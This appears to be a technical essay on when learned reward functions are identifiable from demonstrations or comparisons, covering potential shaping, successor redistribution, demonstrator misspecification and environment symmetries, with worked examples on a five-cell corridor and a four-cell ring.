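# Identifying Reward Functions in Symmetric Environments and Inspecting What Was Learned

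## What a learned reward function is, and when two of them count as the same

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, arrives in a next state and receives a number called the reward. Training shifts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each step (state, action, next state).

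A programmer can write that rule in a line for a board game, but driving is harder. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a driver trades off: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and pedestrians, driving at a reasonable speed, and not changing lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but neither believed he could confidently put weights on these things. Researchers can instead learn the reward function from what people do, or from their judgements of what an agent does. The result is a reward model, usually a neural network.

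Unlike an image classifier, a reward model usually can't be checked against a list of correct outputs. Reward functions with very different values can also lead an agent to exactly the same behaviour, so some differences between the learned reward function and the intended one are harmless. We need a few definitions to distinguish these from the differences that matter.

### A corridor of five cells

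The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a starting distribution, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a course of behaviour is the sum of its rewards after multiplying the reward t steps from the start by γ^t. An optimal policy maximises expected return.

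An agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor whose cells are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It has two actions, left and right, which each move it one cell, but if it walks into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. The corridor's two halves are mirror images, which adds ambiguities of its own. The walk never ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. At each step, the agent receives the reward for the cell it enters or stays in. The intended reward function, called the goal reward here, is 1 for cell 5 and 0 for every other cell.

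An agent that always goes right gets 0 for entering cell 4 and then 1 on every later step, so its return is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. An agent that goes right to cell 5 and then moves back and forth between cells 5 and 4 gets 1 only on every second step, so its return is about 4.74. An agent that always goes left has a return of 0. Going right in every cell is the only optimal policy.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations or from comparisons

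Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain demonstrations of optimal or near-optimal behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the central problem, which they called degeneracy. Many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. These always include the reward function that gives 0 everywhere, since all policies are equally good under it.

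Abbeel and Ng's own method can match an expert's performance without resolving this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until no choice of weights leaves the expert more than a small margin ahead. This works because a policy's return depends on the features only through their discounted totals. Suppose the corridor has one feature per cell. The policy of always going right then has totals of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 for cells 1 to 5, and its return under any per-cell reward is 1 × (reward of cell 4) + 9 × (reward of cell 5). A second policy with the same totals would earn the same return whatever those rewards are. Matching the expert's totals is therefore enough to perform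 as well as the expert, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward function. This is fine if the goal is a policy that drives well, but the learned reward may mislead someone who wants to interpret it or use it in a different environment.

Comparisons suit tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The reward model learns to predict the answers. Its predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

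exp(total reward of A) / [exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B)],

a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. While the reward model learns from the answers, the agent trains on the reward model's current output, and its new behaviour supplies clips for further comparison. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach an agent novel behaviours such as a backflip.

In one clip from the corridor the agent walks 3→4→5, and in another it walks 3→2→1. Under the goal reward their totals are 1 and 0, and the formula predicts that people choose the first about 73% of the time. Adding 1 to the reward of every step changes the totals to 3 and 2, but the prediction stays at 73% because it depends only on the difference. Christiano and colleagues noted this and normalized their model's rewards to a mean of zero, because the data did not determine where zero should be.

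### Equivalent for what purpose

A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, either uniquely or up to a stated set of changes. More demonstrations reduce statistical error, but they cannot distinguish between two reward functions that predict the same demonstrations.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes a data source as a mapping from reward functions to data. Reward functions that map to the same data form a set, and a learner with unlimited data can identify the right set but not the right member. The paper also treats the intended use of a reward function as a mapping, for instance from the reward function to its optimal policies. The data are sufficient for that use if any two reward functions that map to the same data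 also map to the same result, such as the same optimal policies.

Calling two reward functions "equivalent" is therefore incomplete unless we say what they agree on. In the corridor, multiplying the goal reward by 3 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but raises the predicted preference for the clip 3→4→5 from 73% to 95%. So the two reward functions agree on optimal policies but disagree on the comparison data, provided that people's errors really follow the formula. The opposite can happen if the walk ends when the agent reaches cell 5. Adding 1 to every step still doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it changes the optimal policy. Going straight to cell 5 now returns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while wandering among the other cells forever returns 10. This is the dangerous case, because the two reward functions agree on the data but disagree on the optimal policy.

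What each kind of feedback can fix is a long catalogue. Most of it is built from three changes to a reward function.

### Positive scaling

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the goal reward is tripled, always going right returns 27, pacing returns 14.2 and always going left returns 0. The multiplier has to be positive because zero makes all policies equal and −1 makes cell 5 the one place to avoid. A model that outputs 40 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere therefore expresses the same objective as one that outputs 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, and the size of the outputs alone gives no information about what an optimal agent would do.

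### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a less obvious change. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and add to the reward of each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, let the potential of each cell be its number. The step 3→4 then gains 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, the step 4→5 gains 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5, and each further step spent in cell 5 gains 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. To find what this does to the return, discount each added term and keep its two parts separate:

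(3.6 − 3) + (4.05 − 3.6) + (3.645 − 4.05) + …

The second step subtracts the 3.6 that the first step added, and the third subtracts the 4.05 that the second added. This happens on any path, because each step subtracts the discounted potential that the previous step added. After T steps, the total is γ^T times the potential of the last state, minus the potential of the first. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so the return changes by −3, the negative of the potential of cell 3. An agent that always goes left collects −1.2, then −1.1, then −0.1 forever, which with discounting also adds up to −3. Since the agent does not choose where it starts, every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

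*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes precise the analogy with physics that the name "potential shaping" suggests. The return from a shaping term depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps, just as the work done against gravity depends only on a path's starting and ending heights.

Practitioners use shaping to speed up training. Under the goal reward, an agent in cell 3 gets zero reward until it happens to reach cell 5, whereas the shaped reward gives it 0.6 for its first step toward cell 5. To see why the subtraction matters, suppose the designer instead adds a flat bonus of 2 for every move to the right and no penalty for moving back.

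| Policy | Goal reward | Three times the goal reward | Goal reward with shaping | Goal reward with flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 9 | 27 | 6 | 12.8 |
| Pace between cells 5 and 4 | 4.74 | 14.21 | 1.74 | 16.21 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, the agent gets more reward by repeatedly leaving the goal to collect the bonus for returning. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in hand-made training rewards to additions of this sort. They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, an addition that is not potential shaping may make the agent's policy suboptimal. Jenner and colleagues later showed that this holds even when we know that certain transitions are impossible, as long as the agent might have different actions leading to the different next states.

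Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to the reward at each step. In a task that can end, the final state must have a potential of 0, so the states can't all share a nonzero potential. This is why the shift did harm in the version of the corridor that stops at cell 5.

Shaping makes a reward function harder to interpret. In the shaped corridor, moving from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 0.6 and staying in cell 5 earns 0.5, so a reader who assumed that larger rewards mark better outcomes would wrongly conclude that the agent should prefer entering cell 4 to staying at the goal. The shaped reward also no longer depends only on the cell entered, since moving into cell 5 from cell 4 earns 1.5 and staying there earns 0.5.

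### Successor redistribution

The third change applies when an action can lead to several next states. One can raise the reward for some of them and lower it for others, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues, who introduced the idea, call it S′-redistribution.

The corridor as defined is deterministic, but we can make its floor slippery, so that each move fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the agent in its cell. Going right from cell 4 then has an expected goal reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If we change the reward to 0.5 when that move succeeds and 2 when it fails, the expectation is still 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, and every policy keeps its expected return. The new reward therefore has the same optimal policies as the goal reward on this floor, even though it makes no sense as a statement of what the designer wanted, since it gives four times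 as much for slipping as for arriving.

The qualification "on this floor" is essential because shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, while redistribution balances the rewards against one particular set of them. If moves fail nine times in ten instead of two in ten, the agent still does best to stay in cell 5 under the goal reward. Under the redistributed reward, it does better to leave for cell 4, where each failed attempt to return brings in 2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities of two environments differ, a redistribution that is harmless in one can be chosen to give the actions any expected rewards in the other.

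Redistribution can change rewards even when transitions are deterministic. The original corridor has five cells, two actions and five candidate next cells, which makes 50 conceivable steps, but only 10 of them can occur. The other 40, such as a jump from cell 2 to cell 5, can have any reward without affecting any return. A neural network that takes the current and next states as input will still output a reward for each of these impossible steps.

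### Why inspect the reward and not only the agent

One way to evaluate a learned reward function without inspecting it directly is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this rollout method as a common form of evaluation in inverse reinforcement learning. The main objection is that it tests the reward and the training together. If the agent fails, the reward may be wrong, or the reward may be right and the training may have gone badly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that the failure alone is often not enough to tell which. For example, an agent that never reached cell 5 would learn nothing from a correct goal reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) repeats the point and adds that the method can be dangerous where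 safety is critical.

Success is also ambiguous, because an agent can behave well under a wrong reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a model that has learned to rank A first but C above B. The agent goes to A, so the error stays hidden until A becomes unreachable and the agent heads for C, the worst of the three. In the corridor, suppose the learned reward is 1 for cell 5 and, by mistake, 0.5 for cell 1. From cell 3, going right returns 9 and going left returns 4.5. Right remains the best action in every cell, so a perfectly trained agent would behave exactly as it would under the goal reward. If a barrier blocked the way between cells 4 and 5, the agent would walk to cell 1 and stay there. Inspecting the learned reward for cell 1 would have revealed the error beforehand.

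Another argument is that objectives may be easier to understand than the behaviour that serves them. Michaud and colleagues use an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict where the car will end up. Research on primate limb movement, which Abbeel and Ng mention, offers some support from outside machine learning. It explains complicated motions by the simple rule that the limb should move with as little jerk as possible. Michaud and colleagues expect objectives to become even easier to understand relative to behaviour as agents become more capable, since the complexity of human objectives should grow slowly if at all.

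That is a conjecture, and they concede that human objectives are themselves too complicated to write down. The function a network learns for an objective can also look more complicated than the objective itself. "Get to cell 5" is about as simple as an objective can be, but it no longer looks simple once it is shaped by an arbitrary potential, redistributed over slips and padded with 40 meaningless numbers for impossible steps. The case for inspecting rewards is therefore strongest where one can remove these additions, or at least recognise them. Even then, watching the agent is still necessary, because faults from training appear only in its behaviour.

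## What each kind of feedback can determine

One can calculate what unlimited data of the kind used could have determined about the reward function before inspecting the one that was learned. The calculation needs only the environment, the kind of feedback and a model of how people produce that feedback. If two reward functions would have produced the same data, the choice between them came from the learning algorithm, not from the people who supplied the data.

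### Sorting reward functions into groups

Skalse and colleagues put reward functions that yield the same data in the same set, and call the resulting division the invariance partition of the data source. The data suffice for a given use if all reward functions in each set lead to the same result.

Suppose the data are the optimal policy for the corridor, which is to go right in every cell. The goal reward is in the same group as the earlier faulty version, which also gives 0.5 for cell 1, and a "left penalty", which gives −1 for every attempt to go left and 0 for going right, regardless of cell 5. All three work equally well for computing an optimal policy in this corridor, but they lead to different results with the barrier between cells 4 and 5. The faulty version sends the agent to cell 1, as before. The goal reward makes every policy equally good, and the left penalty makes the agent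 walk up to the barrier and stay there. The data are also insufficient to determine why the demonstrator went right.

### Demonstrations

Skalse and colleagues describe everything that shares a group with a given reward function when the data are an optimal policy. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, and then choose rewards so that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and only for them. Every reward function built this way has the same optimal policies, because Ψ(s) is then the best achievable return from state s. The left penalty comes from setting Ψ to 0 everywhere, so that going right must earn exactly 0 and going left can earn anything below 0. A perfect demonstrator therefore reveals which actions are best, but not by how much.

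Even this assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Without that assumption, the reward function that gives 0 everywhere fits again, since an action the demonstrator never takes could be just as good as the one they do take.

Recordings of a perfect demonstrator contain less information than the policy, because they cover only the states the demonstrator visits. A demonstrator who starts in cell 3 and always goes right never shows what they would do in cells 1 and 2. A reward of 0.9 for cell 1 fits their recordings, because going right from cell 3 returns 9 and going left returns 8.1. But an agent that starts in cell 2 and trains on this reward goes left and stays in cell 1.

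An imperfect demonstrator's error rates can distinguish the goal reward from the left penalty, which perfect demonstrations could not do. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value of the action). The value is the expected return from taking the action now and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. With β = 1 and the goal reward, going right from cell 3 is worth 9 and going left is worth 7.29, so the person goes left about 15% of the time. In cell 5 the values are 10 and 9, so the person goes left about 27% of the time. Under the left penalty, going left is worth exactly 1 less than going right in every cell, so the person always has about a 27% chance of going left.

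For a Boltzmann-rational person, the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities, divided by β, is the difference between their values. Potential shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, which leaves the differences unchanged. Successor redistribution doesn't change the values. Skalse and colleagues prove that these two changes are the only ones that leave a Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged, and that the same holds for the maximum-entropy model, in which the person maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly. Recordings of either kind of demonstrator have only one further ambiguity, the rewards of steps that can't be reached from the start, because a person who sometimes errs will eventually try every step that can be reached.

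Scaling is not on this list because tripling the goal reward would cut the error rate in cell 3 from 15% to 0.6%. But we can infer the reward's scale from the error rate only if we know β, since a person with three times the reward and a third of the β would behave identically.

Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the result that, when rewards depend only on the state and action, expert behaviour determines the reward up to a potential. It traces this result to econometrics work from 2002 and machine learning research from 2021.

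### Comparisons, with and without mistakes

Comparisons can fix more than demonstrations, at least on paper. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between clips of any length determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Suppose a person compares a clip of one step with an empty clip, whose total is 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with a noise parameter β as before, the probability p that they prefer the step satisfies

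R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log[p / (1 − p)].

With β = 1, a preference of 73% means that the step has a reward of 1.

In practice, though, researchers don't show people empty clips, and comparisons between clips of equal length leave a constant undetermined. Skalse and colleagues do not settle what happens in general when clips have a minimum or maximum length.

Under this model, a person who sometimes makes mistakes provides better data than one who never does, because how often they make mistakes depends on how far apart the outcomes are in reward. Suppose an agent has a single choice between a sure outcome worth 1 and a gamble with an even chance of 3 or 0. The gamble is better, with an expected reward of 1.5. A person who compares the outcomes without error ranks them in the order 3, 1, 0. They would give the same ranking if the outcomes were worth 1.5, 1 and 0, even though the gamble would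 then be worth only 0.75 and the sure outcome would be better. A person who makes mistakes according to the formula with β = 1 prefers the best outcome to the middle one 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, so their comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

This depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form. Suppose the person presses the wrong button 12% of the time, whatever the outcomes are. They then choose the better outcome in 88% of comparisons for every pair, so the formula implies that the best, middle and worst outcomes are all about 2 apart from each other, which is impossible for three numbers. If the person compares each pair equally often, the best fit spaces the outcomes evenly and values the gamble as highly as the sure outcome, whatever the outcomes' real values are. If only β is wrong, the error is harmless because it scales all the gaps equally.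 The argument also relies on the person judging the same pair many times, since one answer isn't enough to distinguish 62% from 88%.

Asking a person whether they would take the gamble over the sure outcome avoids this reliance on mistakes, because the answer reveals something about the size of the gaps even if the person never errs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived numerical utilities from preferences in this way.

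The following table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for a known environment. A whole walk begins in a starting state and never ends, while a clip can begin anywhere and is finite. Noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β.

| Unlimited data | What they fix | What stays open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of every action under a known policy | Expected reward of every action | Successor redistribution | Yes |
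| Optimal policy | Which actions are best | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Yes |
| Recordings of an optimal demonstrator | Which actions are best in the states visited | The same, plus most of the reward elsewhere | Yes, from the same starting states |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | How much better one action is than another | Potential shaping and successor redistribution | Yes |
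| Return of every whole walk | The score of each walk | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every start; unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Reward of every possible step | Impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole walks | Differences between the scores of walks | Shaping with the same potential at every start; unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Order of the clips | Positive scaling and impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
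| Noiseless comparisons of whole walks | Order of the walks | At least positive scaling, shaping with the same potential at every start, and unreachable steps; the full list is unknown | Not always |
| Noiseless choices between gambles over whole walks | Relative sizes of the gaps between walks | Positive scaling, shaping with the same potential at every start, and unreachable steps | Yes |

The last column is fairly reassuring for someone who only wants to train an agent in the environment the data came from, but less so for someone who wants to inspect the reward function or use it in an environment with different transition probabilities.

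### Rewards that depend only on the state

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state can reduce the ambiguity. In a deterministic environment this rules out redistribution, because each action has one possible next state, and a cell has the same reward however the agent gets there. It also restricts shaping. In the corridor, an agent can enter cell 5 from cell 4 or by staying in cell 5. A shaped reward that depends only on the cell entered must be the same for both steps, so cells 4 and 5 need the same potential. By the same argument for the other cells, all five potentials must be equal. If the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann-rational model with a known β, behaviour in the corridor therefore determines a per-cell reward up to a constant.

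That doesn't work everywhere, as Skalse and colleagues note, because the shaping that remains possible depends on how the states connect. For example, suppose an agent on a ring of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, must move to a neighbouring cell at every step, and the discount factor is still 0.9. Every move is between an odd cell and an even cell, so the odd cells can have one potential and the even cells another. If the odd cells have a potential of 1 and the even cells a potential of −1, shaping adds 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 to the reward for entering an odd cell and −0.9 − 1 = −1.9 to the reward for entering an even cell.

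An agent that starts in an even cell receives

1.9 − 1.71 + 1.539 − … = 1.9 / (1 + 0.9) = 1,

whatever route it takes, because every move changes the colour of the cell on this checkerboard. An agent that starts in an odd cell receives −1. The starting cell fixes the total before the agent acts, so no demonstrator in the table would behave any differently with the checkerboard than without it.

Adding a checkerboard of any size to a reward function on this ring doesn't change how well it explains the demonstrations. For example, if someone intends a reward of 1 for cell 1, a learned version that adds 19 to odd cells and subtracts 19 from even ones explains the demonstrations just as well. Comparisons between clips may not reveal the checkerboard either. If people judge clips by their undiscounted totals, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the checkerboard adds zero to every clip with an even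 number of steps. Clips with an odd number of steps do reveal it, provided that some begin in odd cells and others in even cells.

Either of two small changes to the ring makes the checkerboard visible in behaviour. If the agent can stay in an odd cell, it can collect 1.9 at every step, for a return of up to 19, and a demonstrator with this reward would do so. Adding a fifth cell also works, because two colours can't alternate all the way around a ring of five cells.

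### When demonstrations fix the reward up to a constant

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the general condition behind this example. They consider rewards that depend on the state and action, and walks that stop after a fixed number of steps. Potential shaping can't be detected from behaviour on an endless walk, but on a walk of T steps the discounted potential of the last state remains in the total. The demonstrator therefore has a reason to finish in a state with a high potential, and doing so reveals that potential.

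Their first result covers deterministic environments with one starting state and a maximum-entropy demonstrator. The probability of each walk is then proportional to exp(return), so walk frequencies determine the differences between returns. Each return is a discounted sum of the rewards along the walk, which gives one linear equation per walk. Solving for the reward of every state–action pair requires enough independent equations.

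Whether the equations can fix the reward depends on a graph with a point for each state–action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. When the agent can get from any pair to any other, the equations fix the reward up to a constant, for a long enough horizon, if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle in the graph. Equivalently, there is a number of steps T₀ such that the agent can begin with a pair in its starting state and be at any pair exactly T₀ steps later. A horizon of at least 2T₀ is then sufficient. In the corridor T₀ is 5, so a horizon of 10 is enough. On the ring of four cells every cycle has an even length, so no horizon is long enough.

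A single pair that can follow itself satisfies the condition on cycles, because it is a cycle of length 1. The walls of the corridor provide two such pairs. Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from how it moves through a maze should build the maze so that the mouse can stay still.

Their theorem doesn't extend to random environments in general. They give an example where every action leads to every state with equal probability. The demonstrator then acts uniformly at random even if one state has a reward 10 higher than the others, because nothing they do makes that state more likely. For environments with randomness, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, provide a test that uses linear algebra. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator with a fixed horizon, the policy π satisfies

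λ log π_t(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) − V_t(s),

where λ is the weight of the randomness bonus, the sum runs over the next states s′, and V_t(s) is the best total achievable from state s at time t, including the bonus. The left side is known from behaviour. The unknowns on the right are the rewards r and the totals V, and they enter linearly.

The test goes as follows:

1. Write this equation for every action, every time step and every state that the agent can be in at that time.
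2. Find all changes to r and V that leave the left side unchanged (the kernel of the system).
3. Keep only the part of each change that affects r, and count the independent directions.

Each direction is a pattern that one could add to the learned reward without changing the predicted behaviour. Adding the same constant to every reward is always one such direction. If it is the only one, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. On the ring of four cells, the checkerboard pattern is another direction. Computing the directions takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas checking an earlier condition by Cao and colleagues (2021) takes time exponential in the horizon.

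Shehab and colleagues ran the test on a 5 × 5 grid where moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise send the agent to a random neighbouring cell or leave it in place. With a horizon of 15, the reward was identifiable up to a constant from any starting cell. As expected, it no longer was when they removed the possibility of staying in place. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move then changes the colour of the agent's cell. In two versions with barriers, the test showed that the ambiguity lay in particular strips of cells, whose rewards could change without affecting the policy.

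They also tried assuming that the reward depends only on the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. In one of the barrier grids, this made the reward identifiable for all four placements they show, and for three of them it didn't leave even a constant undetermined. But the assumption only helps if the demonstrator cares about those distances and nothing else.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

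Everything so far assumes that the demonstrator follows the model exactly, which no person does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much a learner can get wrong about the demonstrator and still infer a usable reward.

How well a learner tolerates a wrong model of the demonstrator depends on the model and on how the learned reward will be used. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour still infers the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, which is a weak requirement. A learner that assumes perfect optimality is not robust in this way to any departure from its model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places the maximum-entropy model between the two.

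The result for the Boltzmann-rational model helps with training an agent but not with interpreting the reward. Suppose someone wants to reach cell 5 and goes right 60% of the time in every cell because they are careless. A Boltzmann-rational learner with β = 1 infers that going left is worse by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 everywhere, which is exactly what a left penalty of 0.41 would produce. The optimal policy is correct, but we can't tell from the learned reward that the person was trying to get to cell 5. Skalse and Abate prove that to rank all policies correctly, and not just identify the best ones, the learner can be wrong about β but nothing else.

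Errors about the environment or about how the demonstrator discounts the future are worse. Most methods assume a fixed discount factor, although people seem to discount hyperbolically, at a rate that falls as the delay grows. Even when the demonstrator's factor is fixed, assuming the wrong value can cause trouble. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.8. To any reward that fits, the learner can add a shaping term with a potential of 100 for cell 5, which adds 80 for entering cell 5 from cell 4, −20 for each step spent there and −100 for leaving. With a factor of 0.8 this doesn't change behaviour, because the discounted penalties for staying forever add up to 80 and cancel the reward for entering. With the real factor of 0.9 they add up to 180, so an agent trained on the result would avoid cell 5. A smaller mismatch can cause the same problem, because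 the potential can be as large as we like.

The same happens with transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, the largest possible distance. They prove that no bound below 0.5 on the error can hold, however slightly the learner's transition probabilities differ from the real ones. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

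These are worst cases, and some of them are unlikely. According to one of the theorems, even tiny differences between the assumed and actual behaviour can lead to the largest possible error, but the proof uses reward functions close to zero everywhere. In the corridor, a reward of 0.001 for cell 5 makes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 go right from cell 3 about 50.04% of the time, while the same reward for cell 1 makes it 49.96%. Almost any error will confuse the two rewards, but a person with such weak preferences would be an unusual choice of demonstrator. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest setting a minimum size for the rewards under consideration. A learner that favours small or simple rewards would also be unlikely to add an unnecessary potential of 100. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models caused large errors,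 but that the errors shrank as the models improved. Skalse nonetheless argues in a doctoral thesis of the same title (2025) that no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that a demonstrator's habits and reward generally cannot be inferred together from behaviour alone. A person who always goes right in the corridor may be good at reaching a cell they like, or may have a reward of −1 for cell 5 and reliably choose the worst action. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which recounts this result, instead learns how people behave from a separate set of demonstrations. Its stated guarantee applies only if the new demonstrators behave like those in that set.

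Carelessness can also vary from one part of a task to another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single β with one for each feature of the reward, so that a driver could be consistent about speed but erratic about lane position. The driver's demonstrations are then weak evidence about lane position, even if the driver thinks it important. A learner with a single β would tend to conclude that the driver doesn't care about it. The robot therefore tells the person which features remain underspecified and asks for further demonstrations that address them.

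Evaluators can also misunderstand the behaviour they judge. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers an evaluator who reviews four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Several reward functions then fit all of the evaluator's feedback, and the ambiguity would disappear if the evaluator had noticed the vulnerability. In a second version, the evaluator misreads the same block, but the learner can still infer the correct return function because it knows what the evaluator believed about each block. In practice, someone would have to find out what evaluators overlook, and the feedback alone might not reveal it.

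## Finding the reward functions that a symmetry makes equivalent

Too many reward functions fit the same data to check one by one, and most are implausible, such as a reward shaped with an arbitrary potential of 100. A mirror image of the intended reward is harder to dismiss because it is exactly as simple. If the environment looks the same in a mirror, an inspector can write down the mirrored reward without solving any equations and then check whether the data rule it out.

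### Symmetry of the environment and symmetry of the reward

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the word "environment" for a Markov decision process without its reward function. An environment symmetry is a relabelling of states and actions that leaves the transition probabilities and the starting distribution unchanged. Formally, it consists of a one-to-one map f from the states to themselves and, for each state s, a one-to-one map g from the actions in s to the actions in f(s), such that

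P(f(s′) | f(s), g(a)) = P(s′ | s, a) and μ(f(s)) = μ(s),

where μ is the starting distribution. In the corridor, f sends cell s to cell 6 − s and g swaps left and right. Going right from cell 4 leads to cell 5, and the mirrored move, going left from cell 2, leads to cell 1. The starting cell, 3, is its own mirror image. There are 3,840 ways to reorder the five cells and swap or keep the two actions in each. Only the mirror and the relabelling that changes nothing satisfy the definition.

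The definition doesn't involve the reward. A reward function is invariant if R(f(s), g(a), f(s′)) = R(s, a, s′). For example, if we list the rewards for cells 1 to 5 in order, the reward (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) is invariant, but the goal reward (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) in the same corridor is not.

Much of the literature assumes both kinds of symmetry at once. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, define a group-invariant Markov decision process as one whose transitions and rewards both stay the same under the relabelling. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*. The assumption is very useful for making agents learn faster, which is the goal of this work, because an agent that has learned what to do in cell 4 doesn't have to learn separately what to do in cell 2. In one grid world, Mahajan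 and Tulabandhula (2017), in *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, cut the number of episodes an agent needed from about 136 to 37 this way.

The MDP homomorphism relies on the same assumption. It maps a decision process onto a smaller one by merging states and actions. Merged state–action pairs must have the same reward and the same total probability of leading to each merged state. The states that symmetries carry into one another form an orbit, and we can build the smaller process by merging each orbit into a single state. The corridor's orbits are {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {3}, so it folds at the middle into a corridor of three cells, and its ten state–action pairs become five. Under the reward (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), an optimal policy for the folded corridor gives an optimal policy for the original. We can't fold the corridor under the goal reward, because cells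 1 and 5 would need the same reward.

Someone trying to infer the reward can't assume this much. *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2026) mentions driving as a domain that may be invariant to reflection. Reflection leaves a car's physics roughly unchanged, but it changes which side of the road the car should drive on. A reward learner that treated mirror-image situations as the same could not represent that rule.

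Even in textbook-like examples, the environment tends to have more symmetries than the reward. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) describes a ring of three cells on which the agent moves left or right and should keep returning to cell 2. The paper uses the symmetry that swaps cells 1 and 3 and also swaps the two directions. Without its reward, the ring has six symmetries: the identity, this swap, two rotations and two other reflections. The last four move the goal. By the orbit–stabiliser theorem, the number of different images of a reward function is the number of environment symmetries divided by the number that leave the reward unchanged. For the ring this gives 6 / 2 = 3 reward functions, one with the goal at each cell. For the goal reward in the corridor it gives 2 / 1 = 2, the goal reward and its mirror image (1,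 0, 0, 0, 0).

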